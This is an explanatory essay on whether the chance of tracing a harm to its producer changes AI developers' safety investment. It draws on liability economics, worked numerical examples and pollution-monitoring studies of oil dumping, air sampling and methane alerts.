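# Does the traceability of harm change how much AI developers invest in safety?

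## What does it mean to trace a harm to its producer?

Traceability of harm is how easily people can connect a past harm to the product that caused it and to that product's maker. Economists and lawyers care about it because it affects incentives. A company that expects injured people to identify it has a reason to prevent injuries, since it may have to compensate them, pay a fine or lose customers. It lacks that reason if it expects to stay anonymous. For artificial intelligence (AI), the practical question is whether, and by how much, developers invest more in safety when others can trace harms to their models.

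Two invented cases give the idea some content.

A woman who takes blood thinners asks a chatbot whether she can add an over-the-counter painkiller. The chatbot tells her she can, and nine days later she is in hospital with internal bleeding. The conversation is still in her account, and the company that runs the chatbot has a copy with the date and the model version.

A firm that makes machine parts finds its files encrypted and a ransom note on its computers. Investigators recover the malicious code, and its style suggests that a language model wrote most of it. They cannot tell which model, because the attacker ran it on a private computer and kept no record, and any of a dozen freely downloadable models could have produced the same code. The firm loses far more money than the woman's treatment cost, but the model's developer will probably never learn of the attack.

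Both cases have real counterparts. CBS News's *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, the complaint quotes the chatbot's messages and names the model behind them, GPT-4o. OpenAI responded to the allegations by saying that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies matters. That response disputes responsibility but does not address where the messages came from. For the other case, IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* (2026) describes malware used in a ransomware attack early that year. A language model had probably written it, but IBM could not determine which one. If the attacker used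 an online service, its provider may have a record of the session, but nobody knows which provider to ask.

### From a harm to a cost

Four things have to happen before a harm costs its producer anything:

1. Noticing: somebody sees that a harm has occurred.
2. Product attribution: somebody connects the harm to a particular product.
3. Producer attribution: somebody connects that product to the company or person who made it.
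4. Consequence: the producer pays damages or a fine, or loses sales or reputation.

Harms go unnoticed more often than the two cases suggest. Most people who get a day of stomach cramps from something they ate never find out that food was the cause. *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply*, a report from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, observes that few firms have any incentive to monitor the nation's health in case an outbreak leads back to them. Public agencies run the surveillance networks instead. With AI, slow harms are probably the most likely to go unnoticed. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes harms that build up over many interactions with an AI agent, even though no single interaction looks alarming.

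A victim can also notice a loss without realizing that a product contributed to it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system the criminal used.

Investigators can identify the product that caused a harm without being able to identify its producer. Health officials may establish that bagged spinach made people ill but not know which farm grew it, if several farms supplied the same packing plant. Similarly, an AI model's developer may be hard to identify if somebody has copied the model, altered it and put it online under a new name.

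A producer can escape the consequences of a harm even when everyone knows who caused it. One reason is that the law may give the victim no claim. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a consumer. Under existing US negligence doctrine, the consumer would probably recover nothing from the developer, because the duty to take care covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Suing may also cost too much. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell describes a precaution that would certainly prevent a harm and costs a hundredth as much as the harm. If a lawsuit costs more than the harm, nobody sues, and the producer has no legal reason to take the precaution. Finally, some producers are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets, or assets too far out of a court's reach, to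 pay what they owe.

Buyers can punish a producer without going to court. Shavell notes that customers who know a product's risks will pay less for a risky one, which gives its maker a reason to improve it even without liability. This works better for the woman with the painkiller than for the parts firm, which never bought anything from the model's developer and so can't stop buying from it.

Because the links work in series, a break at any one of them removes the incentive. The parts firm could discover the attack within minutes, hire excellent lawyers and live under the harshest liability statute in the world, and a developer whose model nobody can name would still pay nothing. The woman could hold a perfect transcript in a country whose law gives her no claim, and as long as no regulator or newspaper took an interest, the provider would pay nothing either. (This concerns only the incentive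 that runs through the harm itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues set damages beside rules that mandate safety practices in advance and penalties for breaking those rules, and an inspector can enforce rules of that kind before anyone gets hurt.)

Foodborne illness shows how rarely a harm may lead to consequences for its producer. Hobbs (2006), in *Liability and Traceability in Agri-Food Supply Chains*, cites an estimate by Buzby and Frenzen that less than 0.01% of US cases reach litigation, and fewer still end in compensation. Hobbs suggests that poor traceability may be part of the reason, as may legal ambiguity over whether microbes in food are natural or an adulterant. That ambiguity affects whether a producer faces consequences once identified, so it would remain even if tracing were perfect.

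"Traceability" properly covers only product attribution and producer attribution, but people often use it for the whole chain, from noticing a harm to the consequences for its producer. This loose usage can credit traceability with safety improvements that had another cause. A new liability statute, for example, could make firms more careful by changing the consequences, without making harm any easier to trace. A disease-surveillance network could also make firms more careful. It mainly improves noticing, but the USDA Economic Research Service points out that it also makes regulators more likely to identify the unsafe producer, so it does make harm easier to trace.

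The tracing probability, q, can summarize most of the chain. It is the chance that somebody links a harm, once it has happened, to its producer with enough evidence to have consequences. When q is lower, a producer can expect to answer for a smaller share of its harms. Unnoticed harms lower q just as untraceable ones do, so a low q does not by itself mean that tracing is poor.

### Care, and the two rules for who pays

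Care is what a producer spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. For an AI developer, it means investing in safety by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, building safeguards against misuse, and monitoring for problems after release. It also includes the revenue the developer forgoes by delaying a model or deciding not to release it.

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, has two basic rules. Under strict liability, the producer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care and this caused the harm. Shavell describes negligence as the dominant rule and says strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

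Under strict liability, the woman with the painkiller has to show that the chatbot's advice led to her bleeding. Under negligence, she also has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonably careful company would have, and that this lapse caused her injury. If her complaint is that the developer skipped some safety tests, she needs evidence that those tests would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. A saved conversation proves what the chatbot told her, but very little about what the company did before release. So even when a harm is easy to trace to a developer, it can be hard to hold the developer liable for negligence.

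For AI, the second rule currently matters more. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Courts might also classify AI models as products, which would bring in product liability law, which is strict in some respects and closer to negligence in others. No state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Under any of these rules, a developer that nobody can identify pays no damages.

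### Two ways of offering a model

Developers offer their models in two main ways, and the choice does a lot to determine how traceable they are.

An API-served model runs on its provider's or a partner's computers, and customers reach it over a network. The API (application programming interface) is the channel through which other software sends the model requests and gets answers back. A chatbot on a website works in much the same way. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can record it. The provider can also suspend an account or correct the model when a flaw is found.

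An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can download, run and alter. After release, the developer cannot see what people do with the model and cannot withdraw it. Ramakrishnan stresses that a person with modest technical skill can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. Ramakrishnan adds that victims of a cyberattack will often find it harder to show that a particular model was involved if its weights are public than if the attacker had to use it through an API, where the provider can log use.

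The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. A company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and sell access to it. That company may then have good records, while the developer that trained the model has none.

### Traced to whom?

That hosting company raises the question of which producer to trace a harm to, since an AI product often has several. The developer trains the model, a downstream developer alters it or builds a product on it, and the user types the request. Suppose the woman got her advice from an app that a pharmacy chain had built on someone else's model. Her transcript would identify the pharmacy chain. The harm could be traced further only if the chain had recorded which model, and which version, the app was using that day.

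In the ransomware case, the police might catch the attacker without learning which model wrote the code. The harm would then be traceable to the user but not to the developer. Such traceability would discourage attackers somewhat, but it wouldn't encourage developers to make their models safer.

It matters which party a harm is traced to, because that party gets the incentive to prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general principle that whoever bears a loss has a reason to invest in preventing it, and that where several parties could each reduce a harm, a rule that spares one of them leads that party to do too little. Liability can still be divided among them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when someone downstream removes a model's safeguards, the developer's liability should shrink and that of the deployer or user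 should grow. To apply such a rule, a court would need evidence of who removed which safeguards, not only the name of the model.

Contracts can also shift the cost of liability after the law has assigned it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model of an AI provider and the firms that build on its technology. In one case, making the provider liable changes nobody's investment in safety because the provider passes the cost on through higher access fees. In the more general version, liability makes safety spending more worthwhile but also cuts the profits that firms use to pay for it. The target of tracing can still matter, because a developer needs paying customers to pass a cost on, and one that gives its weights away has no access fee to raise.

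### Why ask this about AI, and where the evidence comes from

AI adds some new difficulties to the old problems of long supply chains and anonymous harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harms from general-purpose AI, partly because such harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and partly because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. AI agents that act with less human oversight add to the uncertainty.

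An AI developer has more control over its traceability than a factory on a river, which can do only so much about how easily people can trace its waste. The developer decides whether to publish its model's weights, and that decision largely determines how easily people can trace harms to it, whatever the reasons for the decision.

Courts have begun to hear the first large group of cases. Ramakrishnan lists many suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, whose chatbots run as online services, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five cases about harm to teenagers. These services have enormous numbers of users, and more users mean more injuries and more lawsuits with or without good records. The number of suits is therefore not good evidence that people sue more when transcripts make harm traceable.

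Litigation over AI harms is too recent to show whether traceable developers take more care, so most of the evidence has to come from older industries. Research on pollution examines what firms did once regulators or neighbours could tell which firm produced which emissions. Research on food and product recalls examines how firms responded once investigators could trace outbreaks and defects to a plant or brand. Differences in liability law help separate the effect of being identified from the effect of having to pay, because some producers are easy to identify but not legally liable.

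None of this research measures AI developers directly. Its closest parallels are with harms like the woman's, where a product fails in ordinary use. The parallel with the parts firm's case is weaker, because a stranger used the product as a weapon, and polluters and food companies seldom have to plan for such customers.

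## In theory, how much does the chance of being traced change the care a producer takes?

Economists usually begin with one producer whose product might injure a stranger. The producer decides how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the chance of harm, p(x), but each extra dollar helps a little less than the one before. If harm happens, it costs the victim H. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its chance) gives the total cost to everyone:

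x + p(x)·H

The best level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, a producer takes every precaution that prevents more than a dollar of expected harm per dollar spent, and no others.

The producer, though, looks only at its own costs. Under strict liability it pays H for each harm that somebody traces to it. The tracing probability is q, so it chooses x to minimise

x + q·p(x)·H

If q is 1, the two sums are identical and the producer takes the best level of care, which is the starting point of Shavell's survey of accident law. If q is lower, preventing a dollar of expected harm saves the producer only q dollars. It therefore stops spending earlier, when the last dollar of care prevents 1/q dollars of expected harm (−p′(x)·H = 1/q). If q is 0.25, the producer skips any precaution that prevents less than four dollars of expected harm per dollar spent. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing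 Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, call this the disappearing defendant problem and prove that care under strict liability rises with q.

Craswell (1999) points out in *Deterrence and Damages* that a producer's care depends on its own estimate of the chance of being traced. Better tracing therefore has no effect on care until producers hear about it.

Pressure from customers to make products safer also depends on tracing, because customers, like courts, have to be able to connect harms to particular firms. In Shavell's survey, if buyers know only the industry's average risk, a firm that spends more on care can't charge more for its product, and without liability no firm spends anything on care.

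### A worked example

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing a $10m harm, and precautions costing $400,000 would cut the chance to 4%. Expected harm would fall from $1m to $400,000. That reduction of $600,000 is more than the precautions' $400,000 cost, so they are worth taking.

Suppose precautions cost a producer $400,000 and reduce expected harm by $600,000. Under strict liability, if the chance of harm being traced to the producer is q, taking the precautions saves it q × $600,000 in expected damages. That covers the cost only if q is at least 2/3. At q = 0.6, the saving is $360,000, so the producer skips precautions that would have left society $200,000 better off.

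Suppose instead that the rule is negligence, and courts treat these precautions as reasonable care. A producer that takes them owes nothing even if harm occurs, so it saves the full q × $1m it would expect to pay without them. The precautions are then worth their cost once q reaches 0.4. This threshold is lower than under strict liability because a careful producer does not have to pay for the remaining 4%.

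Mistakes by courts narrow the gap a little. If courts wrongly found a careful producer negligent in a quarter of the harms traced to it, taking care would save it q × $900,000 and the threshold would rise to about 0.44.

Negligence also gives a careful producer no reason to sell fewer risky products, because the producer pays nothing for the harms that remain. Shavell shows that strict liability does give it a reason, because each product sold still carries some expected liability. In the example, that liability is q × $400,000, so under strict liability poor tracing encourages a producer to sell too much as well as to take too little care.

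### Paying only for the harm that care would have prevented

The figure of 0.4 holds only if a careless producer pays for every harm traced to it, including harms that proper care would not have prevented. Officially, negligence law makes a producer pay only for harms that its lapse caused. Ben-Shahar (1997) credits the legal scholars Grady and Kahan with showing how much this restriction matters, in *Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of the economic literature.

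Kahan gives the example of a sports ground with a nine-foot fence that should be ten feet high. If a ball clears the fence and hits somebody, the owner is liable if it crossed at nine and a half feet but not if it crossed at eleven, because a ten-foot fence would not have stopped it either. A slightly short fence therefore leads to slightly more liability. In the simpler version of negligence, liability jumps when the fence is even an inch too low, because the owner becomes liable for injuries from every ball that clears it.

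In the worked example, four in every ten of the careless producer's harms would have happened even with precautions. If the producer pays only for the other six, skipping the precautions costs it q × $600,000 in expected damages, so they are worth taking only if q is at least 2/3, the same threshold as under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove that, in general, negligence with this causation requirement leads a producer that can pay its damages to take the same care as strict liability does at any q below 1.

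With a fence, a witness may be able to say how high the ball went, but usually nobody can tell whether a given harm is one of the six or one of the four. *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2014) cites evidence that courts in this position often award full damages once they know that the defendant's negligence raised the risk. That would bring the threshold back to 0.4.

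A court that required proof that carelessness "more likely than not" caused the harm would reach the same result here, because the chance that it did is 60%. But if the available precautions could cut the chance of harm only from 10% to 6%, the chance that carelessness was the cause would be 40%, and a producer that skipped the precautions would never pay damages, however cheap they were.

### When the evidence leaves a probability

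Investigators often end up with a probability that a producer caused the harm, rather than the definite answer or failure assumed so far. For example, somebody who lives near a chemical plant develops cancer, and the cause may be the plant's discharges or medical x-rays. Under the threshold rule, the plant's owner pays in full if the plant more likely than not caused the cancer, and otherwise pays nothing.

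The classic analysis of how uncertainty about causation affects incentives is Shavell's *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1983; journal version 1985). In its main example, liability is strict and an accident costs 1,000. A natural accident has a 10% chance of happening whatever the party does, and the party's activity adds a 30% chance of another, so the party causes expected losses of 300. Shavell then varies how many accidents of each kind have a cause that looks ambiguous afterwards.

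| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the party's accidents that look ambiguous | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| Share of natural accidents that look ambiguous | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Chance of an ambiguous accident | 25% | 13.5% |
| Chance that the party caused an ambiguous accident | 80% | 44.4% |
| Chance of an accident clearly due to the party | 10% | 24% |
| Expected liability under the threshold rule | 350 | 240 |
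| Expected liability under proportional liability | 300 | 300 |

In the first case, the party is held liable for every ambiguous accident, including the one in five that had a natural cause. It pays for accidents with a combined chance of 35%, though the accidents it causes have a combined chance of only 30%. In the second case, it isn't held liable for any ambiguous accident and pays only for those that are clearly its own, which have a combined chance of 24%.

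Proportional liability removes both errors. The party pays 800 for each ambiguous accident in the first case and about 444 in the second, plus 1,000 for each accident that is clearly its own. In each case, the payments add up to 300, which is the loss the party causes.

Paying too much in liability doesn't necessarily distort how much care a party takes. Shavell supposes that care would cut the party's risk in the first case from 30% to 28%. Its expected liability would then fall from 350 to 330, and this saving of 20 equals the loss prevented. The extra 50 is a fixed burden that doesn't change the return on care, though it might put the party off the activity altogether.

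A party does take less care when it pays too little for the harm it causes. In another of Shavell's examples, an accident causes a loss of 1,000 and the natural risk is 30%. Care cuts the party's own risk from 10% to 8%, and half of the party's accidents are ambiguous in origin. The party is never the more likely cause of an ambiguous accident, so it pays only for the half that are clearly its own. Care therefore reduces expected losses by 20 but saves the party only 10, the same saving as if q were 0.5.

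The threshold rule can also lead to excessive care. If a large precaution would cut the party's risk in the first case from 30% to 6%, it would also bring the probability in ambiguous cases below one half. The party would then avoid liability in those cases too, so it would save 330 while preventing losses of only 240.

Under the threshold rule, better tracing makes a developer liable only if it raises the probability that the developer caused the harm above 50%. In the ransomware case, the parts firm's attacker might have used any of a dozen models. If all twelve are equally likely, each developer has about an 8% chance of being responsible. If improved forensic methods rule out nine of them, the other three are at 33% each, and still nobody pays. Shavell expects producers to escape liability this way more often as the number of possible culprits grows. The same producer can also escape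 repeatedly. In Ben-Shahar's example, a manufacturer with 40% of a market whose products can't be told apart is never more likely than not to have caused a particular injury, so it never pays.

American courts have sometimes responded with market-share liability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about the drug DES, the court made each manufacturer liable for a share of each victim's harm proportional to its sales. A manufacturer with 40% of sales would then pay 40% of each loss.

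This rule is cruder than the one in Shavell's model, where taking care lowers the party's probability and so its payment, because taking care doesn't lower a manufacturer's market share. If the manufacturer with 40% of sales takes the precautions in the worked example, it prevents $600,000 of expected harm. But its own payments fall by only $240,000, and its competitors get the rest of the saving, so it would skip the precautions. Ben-Shahar attributes this free-rider argument to Marino, and notes that the problem shrinks as a firm's market share grows and vanishes for a monopolist.

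Another critic of proportional liability, Kaye, argues in Ben-Shahar's account that the threshold rule makes smaller errors on average. If a defendant has a 40% chance of having caused a $100 harm, the threshold rule charges nothing, which is wrong by $100 in 40% of cases, for an average error of $40. Proportional liability charges $40 every time, which is wrong by $60 in 40% of cases and by $40 in the rest, for an average error of $48. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures how accurate courts are after a harm, which shows little about whether producers prevent future harms.

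Levmore objects that proportional payments weaken victims' incentive to look for evidence, because victims no longer have to identify the culprit to receive anything. This is a drawback when victims are able to find the evidence. Ben-Shahar adds that the argument reverses if the defendant holds the better evidence, since an innocent defendant who would otherwise have to pay a share of every loss has good reason to produce it.

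### Raising damages to cover the harms nobody traces

Another remedy for a low q is a damages multiplier. If a producer pays for only a quarter of the harm it causes, courts can charge it four times the harm when they catch it. More generally, they can set damages at H/q. The producer then expects to pay q·p(x)·(H/q) = p(x)·H, which is the whole expected harm. In the worked example with q = 0.25, damages are $40m. Under strict liability, the precautions save the producer an expected 0.25 × 6% × $40m = $600,000, so it takes them.

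Craswell traces the idea back to Beccaria and Bentham. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply it to American courts, arguing that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In practice, courts pay a lot of attention to the defendant's wealth and how reprehensible its conduct was, neither of which has much to do with that chance.

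Craswell's main objection is that q, the chance that the producer pays for the harm, may depend on how careful the producer was. His example is a plant with a 1% risk of a toxic leak. A leak would do $6m of damage, or $5m if the firm altered its operations, so the alteration prevents $10,000 of expected harm. If the firm pays for 25% of leaks whether or not it makes the alteration, the alteration saves it only $2,500 in expected damages. Quadruple damages would raise that saving to the full $10,000.

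But suppose courts are more lenient towards a firm that has made the alteration, so that it pays for only 10% of leaks. Its expected liability then drops from $15,000 to $5,000, a saving of $10,000 without any multiplier. Quadruple damages would raise the saving to $40,000, and the firm would be willing to spend up to that much to prevent $10,000 of harm.

Courts could avoid this by calculating the multiplier separately for each defendant, though few legal systems, if any, do so. The multiplier would be four for the careless firm and ten for the careful one, so the careless firm would owe $24m for a $6m leak and the careful firm would owe $50m for a $5m leak.

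How much the objection applies to tracing depends on why q is low. Craswell thinks better behaviour seldom lowers the chance of detection itself, and more often makes regulators less likely to prosecute, or juries less likely to convict or to award large sums. So a fixed multiplier should be safer when it is hard to identify the producer than when it is hard to persuade a court to hold a known producer liable.

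Hylton and Miceli (2002), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, argue that the simple 1/q formula fails in civil cases because the right multiplier also depends on the supply of lawsuits and the cost of litigation. Larger awards lead more victims to sue, which raises q. When the victims are the producer's own customers, they also pay for multiplied damages through higher prices. Craswell (1996), in *Damage Multipliers in Market Relationships*, finds that this could raise or lower the ideal multiplier for customers who dislike risk, though simulations suggest cutting it by roughly 4–40%.

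### Producers that cannot pay

Multipliers get large quickly. At q = 0.01, damages for the $10m harm would be $1bn, and many producers don't have $1bn.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when damages exceed a producer's assets. Somebody with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, since either way they lose everything. In Shavell's model, producers with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and above that level care rises with assets.

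If the producer in the worked example has assets of $15m and q = 0.25, it can pay ordinary damages of $10m in full, but under strict liability those damages make the precautions worth only $150,000 to it. A multiplier of four raises damages to $40m, of which it can pay $15m. The precautions are then worth 0.25 × 6% × $15m = $225,000, still well below their $400,000 cost, so the producer doesn't take them. Even under the simple version of negligence, which requires the least tracing, the precautions are worth $25,000 less to the producer than they cost.

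Better tracing would lead this producer to take care where higher damages can't. Under strict liability, taking care saves the producer money once q reaches about 0.44 with the multiplier, or 2/3 without it. The multiplier can therefore replace some tracing, but only up to the amount the producer's assets can cover.

Negligence gives producers with few assets more reason to take care than strict liability does, a general result that Shavell proves. Suppose tracing is perfect and the harm is $10m. Under strict liability, the precautions pay only for producers with at least $6.7m in assets. Under simple negligence, $4m is enough, because taking care removes the whole 10% chance of losing everything. When courts apply the causation requirement and charge only for harms that care would have prevented, the threshold goes back up to $6.7m.

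Stremitzer and Tabbach use this weakness to argue for proportional liability. A careless producer in the example would pay $6m for each harm, or 60% of the damage, because there is a 60% chance that its carelessness was to blame. A producer with $4m would lose everything, so it takes care, just as it would if it owed the full $10m. In their model, proportional liability also works better than full damages when courts set the standard of care too high. However, it does not make up for poor tracing. At q = 0.5, even a rich producer skips the precautions, because it expects to pay only $300,000 if it does.

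Producers with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance, even though an insurer could pay the damages they can't. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. For a producer with $15m facing $40m in damages, the share is five-eighths. An insured producer may also take less care than before, unless the insurer can observe its precautions and adjust the premium.

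The analysis so far covers precautions that make harm less likely. Others, like lifeboats and seat belts, make it less severe, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that a producer with too few assets to cover the harm may have no incentive to take them. A producer with $5m gains nothing by reducing a $10m harm to $6m, because even with perfect tracing it would lose its $5m in both cases.

They also find that a lower q can sometimes bring a producer's care closer to the best level. Victims can't claim money already spent on care, so a producer at risk of bankruptcy takes care partly at their expense. In the $15m example, this subsidy adds only about $4,000 to the value of the precautions. In some versions of the model, however, it is large enough for the producer to take too much care, and a somewhat lower q then reduces the excess.

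### Where better tracing should change behaviour

The table gives the lowest q at which the producer in the worked example takes the precautions, with ordinary damages and no multiplier. "Never" means the producer does not take them even with perfect tracing.

| Producer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, paying for every traced harm | Negligence, paying only for harm that care would have prevented |
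|---|---|---|---|
| $10m or more | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| $8m | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| $6m | never | 0.67 | never |
| $3m | never | never | never |

Raising q from 0.05 to 0.35, a sevenfold increase in the chance of being traced, changes no decision in the table, but raising it from 0.35 to 0.45 changes one. Once q passes a producer's threshold, raising it more does not affect the producer's care. For example, a rich producer under simple negligence takes the same care at q = 0.4 as at q = 1.

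Real producers can usually buy care in smaller amounts, so their spending responds more smoothly to q, though over some ranges of q it still doesn't change. Suppose the harm is still $10m and its chance still starts at 10%, but every $140,000 spent on care halves the chance. Under strict liability, a producer with ample assets and q = 1 spends about $323,000, which lowers the chance to 2%. At q = 0.5 it spends $183,000 and the chance is 4%. At q = 0.25 it spends $43,000 and the chance is 8%. Below roughly q = 0.2 it spends nothing. Doubling q from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore doesn't reduce the risk, while doubling it from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the risk by four percentage points, and doubling it again reduces it by two more.

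If producers can't respond by hiding evidence, the theory predicts that better tracing will never reduce care, except in unusual cases such as the bankruptcy subsidy. How much it increases care depends on the liability rule, what producers can afford to pay and how good tracing already was. A study could find no effect when q rises from 2% to 10%, and a large effect when q later rises from 30% to 60% in the same industry. Likewise, a strong response among large, solvent firms under strict liability would be weak evidence of how start-ups with $3m in the bank would respond.

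## Did polluters cut pollution when it could be traced to them?

Pollution is a good test of the theory because new instruments sometimes make polluters easier to identify while the ships, factories and laws stay much the same. Ships in the North Sea and cities in the United States both responded to small differences in the chance of facing consequences, but part of their response was to move pollution to times when nobody could prove it. When satellites began tracing methane leaks, the alerts carried no penalty, and most went unanswered.

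### Oil slicks before and after sunset

Ships produce oily waste as they run. Crews are supposed to burn it on board or hand it over in port, but some still pump it into the sea. *Legal and Extralegal Enforcement of Pollution by Seagoing Vessels* attributes this partly to the cost of port disposal in a fiercely competitive trade.

Dutch Coast Guard aircraft search for oil slicks with radar, which works day and night but shows only a spot on the water. An observer on the plane can confirm by sight that the spot is oil, but only in daylight, so a shipowner can contest nighttime evidence in court. Satellites can also detect possible slicks, but an aircraft or some other check has to confirm that they are mineral oil, according to the Bonn Agreement's *Aerial Operations Handbook*, the manual for pollution patrols over the North Sea.

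Vollaard's *Temporal displacement of environmental crime* (2017) uses this gap to test whether ships respond to the chance of conviction, with data from surveillance flights over the Dutch part of the North Sea between 1992 and 2011. At sunset the tracing probability, q, drops, while the law, the fine and the ship stay the same. Radar still finds the spot, but nobody can prove that there was any oil. Of the four links between a harm and a cost to its producer, the link that weakens is therefore noticing, in the sense of having evidence that a court would accept.

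Vollaard used the seasons to separate the effect of darkness from that of routine, since crews might clean out their engine rooms in the evening for reasons unrelated to the Coast Guard. The Dutch sun sets at about half past four in December and about ten in June, so eight in the evening is dark in one month and light in the other. If routine explained the timing, discharges would rise at the same hour all year. Instead, Vollaard found that they rose suddenly after sunset, whatever time the sun set.

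Measurement error seems unlikely to explain the jump. Observers can rule out spots that aren't oil by day but not by night, which could inflate the night-time count, but this would presumably have happened throughout the period. Vollaard's 2015 working paper on the same flights found a shift towards darkness only after 1999, when the rules became stricter. Vollaard is also more cautious about the size of the shift in the working paper, because total discharges had already fallen considerably by the time ships began to favour the dark, making the shift relatively small in absolute terms. The published version puts more weight on its conclusion that "even a tiny chance of getting caught" can have a major effect on behaviour.

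McDaid's *Half a million liters of oil dumped annually in North Sea* reports on a 20-year study for the Dutch police academy. Ships were illegally dumping about half a million litres a year, mostly at night. Very few paid a fine, yet illegal discharges had fallen by more than three-quarters since 1992. The jump at sunset is better evidence that darkness encouraged dumping than the night-time majority is, since about half of all hours in a year are dark.

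The aircraft were not the only change that could explain that fall. *Twenty years of Belgian North Sea aerial surveillance* (Lagring, Degraer and colleagues, 2012) found that oil pollution in the neighbouring Belgian waters came down in steps. The steps coincided with the North Sea's designation in 1999 as an area with stricter discharge rules, and with a European directive on waste facilities in ports. The directive made ships pay towards those facilities whether or not they used them, which removed much of the saving from dumping at sea. Belgian aircraft had been patrolling since 1991, before either change. The patrols may well have been necessary for the new rules to work, but we can't tell from the data how much discharges would have fallen without the patrols.

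The sunset result is therefore good evidence that crews notice q, but weaker evidence that a higher q makes them pollute less. Waiting a few hours for darkness costs a ship almost nothing, so even a small expected fine makes it worthwhile. Paying a port to take the waste costs more, so a fine large enough to make a crew wait until dark may be far too small to stop it from dumping oil.

### Air quality on days without a measurement

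Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) finds a similar pattern on land. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors for airborne particles take a sample only once every six days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the schedule in advance, so anyone can look up the sampling days.

Satellites also estimate particle levels, including on days when the monitors don't sample. Zou compared satellite readings over the monitored areas and found that particle levels were about 1.6% lower on sampling days than on the days between. The difference was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. This fits the theory's prediction that better monitoring changes behaviour mainly where it changes the expected penalty.

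The sampling calendar affects only whether pollution is noticed, not whether it can be traced to a polluter. A monitor measures the air of a whole neighbourhood and can't identify the factory or road that polluted it. If the readings are too high, the whole area falls out of compliance and faces tighter regulation. A single factory has little reason to cut its emissions to lower the shared reading, because of the same free-rider problem as under market-share liability. Local governments have more reason to act, and Zou found that cities issued more air-quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that officials helped to coordinate the reductions.

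Polluters who responded must have cut their own emissions by more than the 1.6% average, because that figure covers all the particles above a monitor, including dust and smoke from sources that nobody in the city controls. Daily sampling wouldn't necessarily make every day as clean as a sampling day, because a plant may be able to postpone polluting work for a day but not indefinitely. If it can't postpone the work, it has to decide whether to pay for cleaner equipment.

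### Methane leaks seen from space

In both of those studies, polluters faced some legal consequence if the evidence was good enough. The United Nations' system for tracing methane leaks is closer to a case where the evidence is often good but there is no penalty.

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas. Oil and gas sites release it through faulty equipment and deliberately, for example when a crew empties a pipeline for maintenance. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched its Methane Alert and Response System in 2023. Analysts examine images from more than a dozen satellites, verify each large plume, work out which site it came from, and send an alert within 15 days of the observation. The alerts go to "focal points", contacts responsible for coordinating a response, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Global Methane Tracker 2026*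 (2026). UNEP encourages countries and operators to investigate and act, but it can't fine them.

The system therefore makes pollution easier to notice and improves both kinds of attribution, but it leaves any consequences for polluters to national governments. The table shows how the replies have changed over time.

| | Alerts sent since launch | Alerts answered | Sources with confirmed cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
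| Late 2024 | over 1,200 | about 1% | about 6 |
| October 2025 | over 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | over 5,000 | 13% | over 40 |

The 2024 response rate comes from UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2024*, and the number of alerts a year later comes from UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025*. The 12% comes from IISD's *UN report calls for scaling action on methane through data driven solutions*. Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* reports the 25 confirmed cuts, 19 of them from the previous November or later, which leaves about six before then. The last row is from UNEP (2026). At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, UNEP raised the count of confirmed cuts to 46 sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

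UNEP counts an alert as answered when somebody investigates and sends information back, even if the operator only explains the plume and changes nothing. An operator that fixes a leak without telling UNEP is counted as not having responded.

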